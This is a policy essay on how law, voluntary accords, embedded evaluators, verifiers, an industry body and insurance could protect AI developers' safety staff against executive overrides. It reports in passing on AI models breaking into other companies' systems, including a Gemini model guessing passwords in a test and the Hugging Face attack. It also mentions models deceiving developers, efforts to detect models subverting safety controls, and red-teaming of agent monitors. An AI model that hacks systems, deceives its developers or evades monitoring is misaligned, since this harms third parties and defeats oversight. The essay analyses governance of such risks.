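The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test after guessing passwords that it treated as legitimate targets. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Soares that even staff at AI laboratories "feel powerless to control the pace of change".

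### The European code on internal oversight

The EU sets out its most detailed expectations of a safety function in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the others must show it another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

The code's chapter on safety and security divides responsibility for systemic risk among four roles. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages the risk. Executives are responsible for the risks their work creates. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and should not also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the company's risk management works, with help from outsiders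 where appropriate. Banks divide responsibility in much the same way under their "three lines of defence" model.

If applied strictly, this would constrain developers. Anthropic, for example, might have to give the monitoring role to someone other than its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is a co-founder.

The code also asks companies to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information. It asks managers to let employees challenge decisions and to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who bring the authorities well-founded concerns about systemic risk.

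The code does not give the monitoring executive stop authority. It also does not require the board to approve that person's dismissal, whereas the board of a large American bank must approve the dismissal of its head of risk. A chief executive could follow the recommended structure and still appoint somebody unlikely to object.

### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe their internal governance, but they decide what that governance is. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks.

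Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of these incidents is narrow, and a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. An attack on another company's computers that hurt nobody would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model having deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

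Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. No inspector checks whether a company's safety committee meets or whether anybody listens to it. Two other California bills dealt with outside checks. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed licensed private verifiers.

New York's RAISE Act resembles the Californian law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. New York might oversee developers more actively than California, because the department's staff know what routine supervision involves. But the office would also have to act on what it found, which Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to do.

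### The federal government, Britain and China

No federal statute in the United States gives an agency general authority over frontier models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine such models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Dean Ball argues that a 2026 executive order works as a licensing regime in practice, which is a good reason not to rely only on the word "voluntary". Export controls can also stop a company from supplying a model abroad, as the EU's cybersecurity agency discovered. But neither the scheme nor export controls require a company to listen to its safety staff.

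Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to share. It can tell a company that a model is dangerous, but it has no statutory power to demand access to a model or prevent its release. A British safety officer would have to rely for protection on the general whistleblower law that Paul Moore used against HBOS.

China comes closest to licensing. Under rules in force since 15 August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can inspect the service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. They can impose fines under other laws, such as the personal information law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover.

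This does not necessarily make Chinese safety staff more independent. The rules focus heavily on content that the state considers harmful, and they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. The regulator could quickly close a public chatbot, but the rules might give little help to an engineer who feared losing control of an experimental agent.

### If a chief executive overruled the safety head

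To see the differences, suppose an American developer covered by these laws also sells its models in Europe and has signed the code. Its head of safety thinks a new model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion in harm and asks for a delay. The chief executive disagrees and releases the model.

No American law requires the company to report that its safety head objected. SB 53 would require a public summary of the risk assessment and forbid materially misleading statements about the risk, but the company could describe its tests accurately without mentioning the objection. The RAISE Act will not change this. Britain would not require any report, and China's registration system does not require a record of dissent.

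The European code goes further. A signatory must send the AI Office a report by the time of the release, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed. An honest account of that decision would probably include the safety head's objection. But the code does not expressly require the company to report that it rejected the safety head's advice, whereas a British nuclear operator must report rejecting its committee's advice. A company could write that its leadership "considered a range of views" and leave the officials to ask what those views were.

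**Could an official find out?** The AI Office could ask for the underlying documents, or the safety head could report through the Office's whistleblower channel. In California, the safety head could write to the attorney general, who could then issue a subpoena. Without a tip, an American official would have little reason to look until something went wrong. Discovery therefore depends heavily on whether the safety head will risk their career to report.

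None of these regimes makes it unlawful in itself for a chief executive to override the safety head. In California, an override would break the law if the company's published framework required the safety head's consent, but it could be lawful if the framework made the safety head an adviser. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising its safety staff less authority. The EU has more room to act, because the AI Office can decide that a company failed to reduce a systemic risk even if the company followed its own procedure.

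The maximum fines in California and Europe also differ enormously. In the first section's example, the firm lost $500 million by waiting, and its own share of the expected harm was $60 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would raise the expected cost of going ahead to $61 million, even if the firm was certain to pay it. Ten violations would raise it to $70 million. A developer with turnover of $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate in the summer of 2026, could face a European fine of up to $1.95 billion. A 23% chance of paying that would be enough to make waiting cheaper.

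The European figure is a maximum, however, and a manager who remembered that Roche escaped a fine might put the chance of a maximum AI fine well below 23%. Withdrawing the model from Europe could cost the developer more than the fine, which is one reason the Commission might hesitate to order it.

California gives safety heads the best protection from dismissal in the United States. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over them. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

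An employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A company might still meet this high standard if the employee had breached its information policies, as OpenAI says three safety researchers it dismissed had done. The law also does not protect disclosures to journalists in the same way.

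EU whistleblower law covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, but a safety head employed in San Francisco might struggle to use it. In New York, general labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If the developer is listed on an American stock exchange, federal law protects staff who report suspected securities fraud. None of these laws gives the safety head a secure post, and a chief executive can usually replace one for excessive caution, provided the decision was not retaliation for a protected report.

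### Demands and lawsuits after the harm

American authorities have been more active since the break-ins, using older laws. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency can investigate unfair or deceptive practices and had not said whether it had found any violation.

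On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long and sought marketing material and privacy policies as well as documents about the incidents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency also planned to send demands to other organisations.

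These demands could uncover a safety officer's old memo, which gives managers some reason to take the next one seriously. But consumer law is a poor fit for an internal dispute. If a company never told the public that its safety head could block a release, it has not deceived anyone by overruling that person. The FTC would then have to argue that the release was unfair to consumers, and it usually cannot impose a fine for a first offence of this kind. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* described the task force as aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation.

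Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, alleging among other things that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings. On 28 September he asked a state court for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and third-party approval. Uthmeier also wants the company to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and to stop describing it as safe.

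If the court granted the main request, it would in effect create a licensing system for one company. Uthmeier argues that he needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, because Florida's consumer law expressly allows injunctions. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) explained that under that standard he would not have to prove irreparable harm. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would work with Florida and other states on industry-wide rules. The judge had not yet ruled when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* was published.

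An injunction can be quick and severe, but someone must bring a case and persuade a judge who may know little about AI. An inspector can ask about a small problem before anyone knows whether it broke a law. Outside bodies learn about near misses in hospitals and reactors this way. The Florida motion and California's lawsuit followed incidents that were already public, and California says it still does not know the full extent of OpenAI's violations, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

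By early December 2026, there seemed to be no public record of a fine under the AI Act or SB 53. This is not surprising in Europe, where the power to impose fines was four months old. But a safety head could not yet point to another company that had been fined for ignoring its own safety head.

### The White House accord on internal controls

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it contains more about safety functions than any federal statute does.

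The companies promised four layers of control. First, they will monitor their models during training and use, especially for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and make sure the models do not hack other systems. Second, they will "empower an internal team" to check that these controls work and that any problems are fixed, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee will receive reports from the other three layers and oversee the fixes.

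The reporting line to the board is valuable because it could let a safety team reach the directors without going through the chief executive. It would be a larger change at Meta or xAI than at OpenAI, which already had a safety committee. But the accord does not define "empower". It gives neither the team nor the committee authority to stop a release, protects nobody from dismissal, and does not require a company to tell the government about an override.

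Each company can also choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method and the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract may hesitate to criticise it, a conflict KPMG also faced at HBOS. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said on a December panel that his state was considering how to prevent such conflicts (Keith, 2026, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

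The accord's defenders can argue that companies will adopt these controls by agreement faster than Congress could write a law. The accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If a company publicly claims to follow the accord and does not, the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive. Until then, a safety head could remind the chief executive of the promise made to the president. That could carry some weight, though a president who wanted faster development might be happy to see the promise ignored.

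### Federal attempts to block state laws

The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on them until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that December, telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 still took effect in January.

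The White House has had more success stopping a bill before it became law. Fiefia's Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. In February 2026 the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to a leader of the state senate. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the bill had passed a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate. The episode suggests that federal pressure can weaken state protection for safety staff without any vote in Congress.

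The argument for a single national rule has some merit. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, told the December panel that conflicting state requirements are especially expensive for smaller businesses. A common standard could also reduce D, the cost of delay. But a federal law that blocked state duties without comparable replacements would leave safety staff with less outside support than they have now.

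Proposals in Congress would limit what states can require of AI developers. In June, a House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new requirements on frontier developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could affect California, New York and Illinois, where lawmakers have taken up SB 315.

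In November Trahan outlined a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can still veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models but warned that divided government made their scope and timing uncertain. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session.

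## Proposed substitutes for a regulator of AI developers

AI companies and legal scholars have proposed several ways to put outside pressure on a developer without creating a full regulator. A developer could let outside evaluators work in its offices. The state could license private firms to certify developers. An industry body could police its members under government supervision, or the law could require developers to carry insurance.

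A company can admit evaluators voluntarily, but it can also withdraw their access later. The other arrangements would have little force without a statute. The table shows which terms of the earlier inequality each arrangement would mainly change. In that inequality, q is the chance that an outsider detects an override, S is the punishment, R is the damage to reputation, D is the cost of delay, and f is the share of the harm that the developer pays for.

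| Substitute | Terms it mainly changes | Needs a statute? | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Raises q and R | No | The developer |
| Licensed private verifiers | Raise q, and S if certification is compulsory | Yes | The legislature |
| Supervised industry body | Lowers D, raises q and S | Yes | The legislature |
| Insurance | Makes the firm pay for risk in advance, raises S if cover is compulsory | Only if compulsory | The developer if voluntary, otherwise the legislature |

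### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first step was for each developer to host embedded evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic already releases hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, cited this line to support her view that a long report is not necessarily complete. Sam Altman soon pledged that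 OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, the nonprofit that had examined the Hugging Face attack. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the main terms. Six METR employees have office space and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models are off limits. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

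METR is so far the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's permission to publish.

A third evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture may meet that standard because it is large enough to survive without Anthropic. But a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, a stricter and probably better test.

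METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research*. METR's *Updates* reports that the organization raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it does not need developers' money. However, METR still needs their permission to work inside their companies, and a developer might not invite it back after harsh criticism.

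METR's record so far is reassuring on this point. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of AI that automates AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought was little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. However, the review challenged Anthropic's reasoning and did not delay a product.

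### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The agreements differ, but none clearly gives the access Altman had promised.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their safety training or the controls on them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team may examine only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

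METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than oversight.

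*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's review in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce accepts no payment and controls its own report. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

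That last restriction is serious because the Hugging Face attack came from unreleased models. If Transluce had found the same danger a month earlier, it could not have told the public. But it could have told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report and which Transluce can approach directly about disputes. The pilot therefore gives the committee a source of information besides OpenAI's own staff.

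Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation. A company whose models can carry out cyberattacks has good reason to start with limited access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027, which should show whether the limits were temporary.

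### Whether a safety officer could use the evaluators

If Anthropic's chief executive overruled its head of safety, the head of safety could tell the METR researchers who work in its offices. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, and METR can publish its conclusions about the company's practices. This should raise q considerably, although METR has not promised to report every override.

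The same conversation would be riskier at OpenAI. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wanted to complain about an executive would probably not want the company involved. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

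OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October makes this worse. According to KJZZ, one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI gives a different reason for the dismissals, but a cautious employee may still avoid the evaluators.

Evaluators cannot fine anyone, so S stays at zero unless a prosecutor or regulator acts on their findings. Any pressure has to come through R. In the first section's example, a delay cost the firm $500 million and its own exposure to the harm was $60 million, so bad publicity would have to cost it at least $440 million to change the decision. That is less than 0.05% of the value of a $1 trillion company, and a damning report could easily cost more. But investors might also be pleased that the company released its product on time.

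Evaluators can also help by finding what the safety staff have missed. In the autumn one person from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. If a safety function is failing because it does not know what is happening, as at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, this help may be more useful than protection from the chief executive.

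The evaluators have limited capacity, though. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A bank supervisor who visits year after year can learn how the bank normally works, and METR's staff at Anthropic might eventually learn the same about that company.

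Outside reviewers can stay at Anthropic only while the company wants them. No published term would stop Anthropic or OpenAI from ending its programme, and OpenAI's pilots expire by themselves. Publicity is the best reply to this objection, but it might not deter either developer. METR could announce that it had lost its access, and journalists would ask why, but the Washington Post survived the embarrassment of letting its ombudsman's contract expire, and Anthropic survived dropping its pledge to pause.

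Amodei does not seem to regard evaluators as a permanent replacement for law. He proposed them alongside regulation, and according to The Decoder, he had called earlier in 2026 for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block dangerous models. Such an agency would be a regulator in the full sense. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed up with principles for legislation.

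### Private verifiers with a state licence

Some scholars want the state to license private organisations to check developers, which would use government power without requiring the government to employ many experts. In Gillian Hadfield's version, called regulatory markets, the government sets the required safety results, and developers must buy oversight from competing private regulators that the government licenses. Dean Ball's version, private governance, is voluntary. A developer that submits to a certified private body receives protection from some lawsuits. The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

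Supporters argue that private verifiers would understand the technology better than an agency and could update their standards faster. A verifier that regularly examined a company's decisions could raise q, provided it had to report what it found. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme that lets a state department approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of these verifiers would help a company in court but would not fully protect it, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

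Protection from lawsuits can weaken a safety officer's position because it reduces f. In the example, the firm expected to lose $60 million if it went ahead, and a complete shield would remove that loss. A verifier could threaten to withdraw the certificate, but for this one release, that would only restore the $60 million expected loss. The threat could not outweigh a delay costing $500 million unless the firm also lost protection for its other products. Hadfield's version is much stronger because a developer could not release the model at all without a verifier's approval.

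LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that under most of these proposals the developer would choose and pay its verifier. Verifiers may then compete to be lenient, although competition is supposed to make them better. KPMG had a similar conflict of interest when it investigated Paul Moore's complaint at HBOS.

The supporters' main answer is that a verifier could lose its licence. Ball's version would also punish members collectively. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains that if one member's safety failure led the government to decertify the private body, every member would lose its legal protection. Careful companies would therefore avoid a lax body. Thomas doubts that this would work for a body with only a few members, since each would face pressure from few others.

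Another of his objections to Hadfield's version is that a government that sets only the results it wants must check whether verifiers measure those results correctly. It would have to run its own tests, and so would need much of the expertise that licensing was supposed to make unnecessary.

The choice of verifier seems easier to fix. An agency could assign a verifier to each developer and collect the fee itself. The verifier would have little reason to please the developer, although it might still hope for consulting work later. This would make verifiers more like bank examiners and reduce the competition that their supporters value.

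### An industry body with an agency behind it

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposes that AI developers regulate each other. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so expulsion ends its business. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and their fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

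For AI, Congress would create a similar agency and require every developer above a certain size to join the industry body. Thomas suggests building on the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association that includes every major American developer except xAI. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. If a model scored above a danger threshold in a test for biological risks, its developer would have to complete further tests before release. If the developer skipped them, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer.

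This is the only one of the four substitutes designed mainly to reduce D, because its rules would hold back a developer's rivals too. Developers who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. Amodei thinks coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. FINRA's members, by contrast, can agree on standards because a statute allows it.

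Thomas goes too far when he writes that no developer would suffer a competitive disadvantage, because an American body could not bind a Chinese developer. In the example, $450 million of the $500 million cost of delay came from customers lost to faster rivals. If foreign developers took a third of those customers, joining the body would reduce the cost of delay only to $200 million. The firm's own exposure is $60 million, so it would still override its safety function unless the body's fines added the remaining $140 million to the expected cost of an override. Without common rules, the amount needed would be $440 million.

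The industry might also capture the body. An AI version would have perhaps a dozen members, all rich and politically powerful, and each would help write the rules it had to follow. Thomas replies that an agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, and that it can watch a dozen companies more closely than 3,000. Developers already influence policy through private lobbying, and he would prefer that they do it through a public procedure. His argument depends on the agency being willing to overrule the industry. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, likewise achieved much more with a strong regulator behind it.

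Thomas does not discuss how having so few members would make it harder to expel one. FINRA can expel a broker without disrupting the market much, but a body that closed one of five leading AI developers would also hurt the hospitals, banks and government departments that used that developer's models. The body would probably be more willing to suspend a single unreleased model, since nobody would depend on it yet.

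Such a body could also protect safety functions directly. FINRA's rules already cover how firms supervise their employees and comply with the law, and FINRA created a whistleblower office after failing to catch the fraudster Bernie Madoff. An AI body could require each member to give its head of safety job security and to report every override. Developers would then not have to worry that rivals had given their safety staff less power. But the members would have to vote for such a rule, or the agency would have to insist on it.

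### Insurance against a catastrophe

LawAI proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to verifiers chosen by developers. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose its own money. It could ask to see incident logs and raise the premium if they revealed problems, so the developer would start paying for a risk long before any lawsuit. A safety officer could then show colleagues the higher premium rather than a forecast of possible harm.

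Unless the insurer keeps checking, insurance can also lead a company to take more risks, because the company bears less of the harm itself. If the premium is fixed for a calendar year, an override in March doesn't raise it until the following January. A policy that required the company to report overrides would avoid this problem.

According to Thomas, cyber insurers failed for decades to make their customers more secure. They have done better in the past several years, mainly by insisting on well-known precautions such as multi-factor authentication and prompt software updates. Thomas concludes that insurers can remove the worst practices but are unlikely to identify the best ones for advanced AI. Removing the worst practices would still be useful. OpenAI was not running its systems for monitoring models' reasoning on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and an insurer could have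 required that monitoring without a deep understanding of AI.

The size of a potential catastrophe is a bigger problem for insurers. According to Thomas, private nuclear insurers together provide policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner, and the government provides more cover above that. Amodei warns that a capable and badly misaligned swarm of AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $500 million policy would cover 0.25% of a $200 billion loss.

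Insurance would also add little to the cost of a risky release. If the release had a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the insurer's loss were capped at $500 million, the insurer would expect to lose at most $10 million. Even if it charged the developer several times that, the premium would be far less than the cost of delaying the release.

Higher liability without insurance runs into the same limit, because a company has little reason to fear damages beyond what it can pay. Some scholars would therefore award punitive damages for near misses, while the company can still pay. Thomas objects that a statute or a court would first have to define a near miss, and that the definition could soon be out of date. The more than 80 incidents in California's complaint against OpenAI illustrate the problem, since some may have been minor. A company that expected to pay for each incident would also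 have a reason to stop counting them.

If insurance were compulsory, an insurer could still stop a release by refusing to cover it. The developer would then have to wait, improve the model or find another insurer, so the refusal would work much like a regulator's refusal of a licence. The insurer also has different incentives from a verifier that the developer hires, because it could lose up to $500 million by wrongly agreeing to cover a model but only a premium by wrongly refusing. Insurers might therefore be too cautious about models that are useful and reasonably safe. A public agency would also have to set the minimum amount of cover and check that every developer had it.
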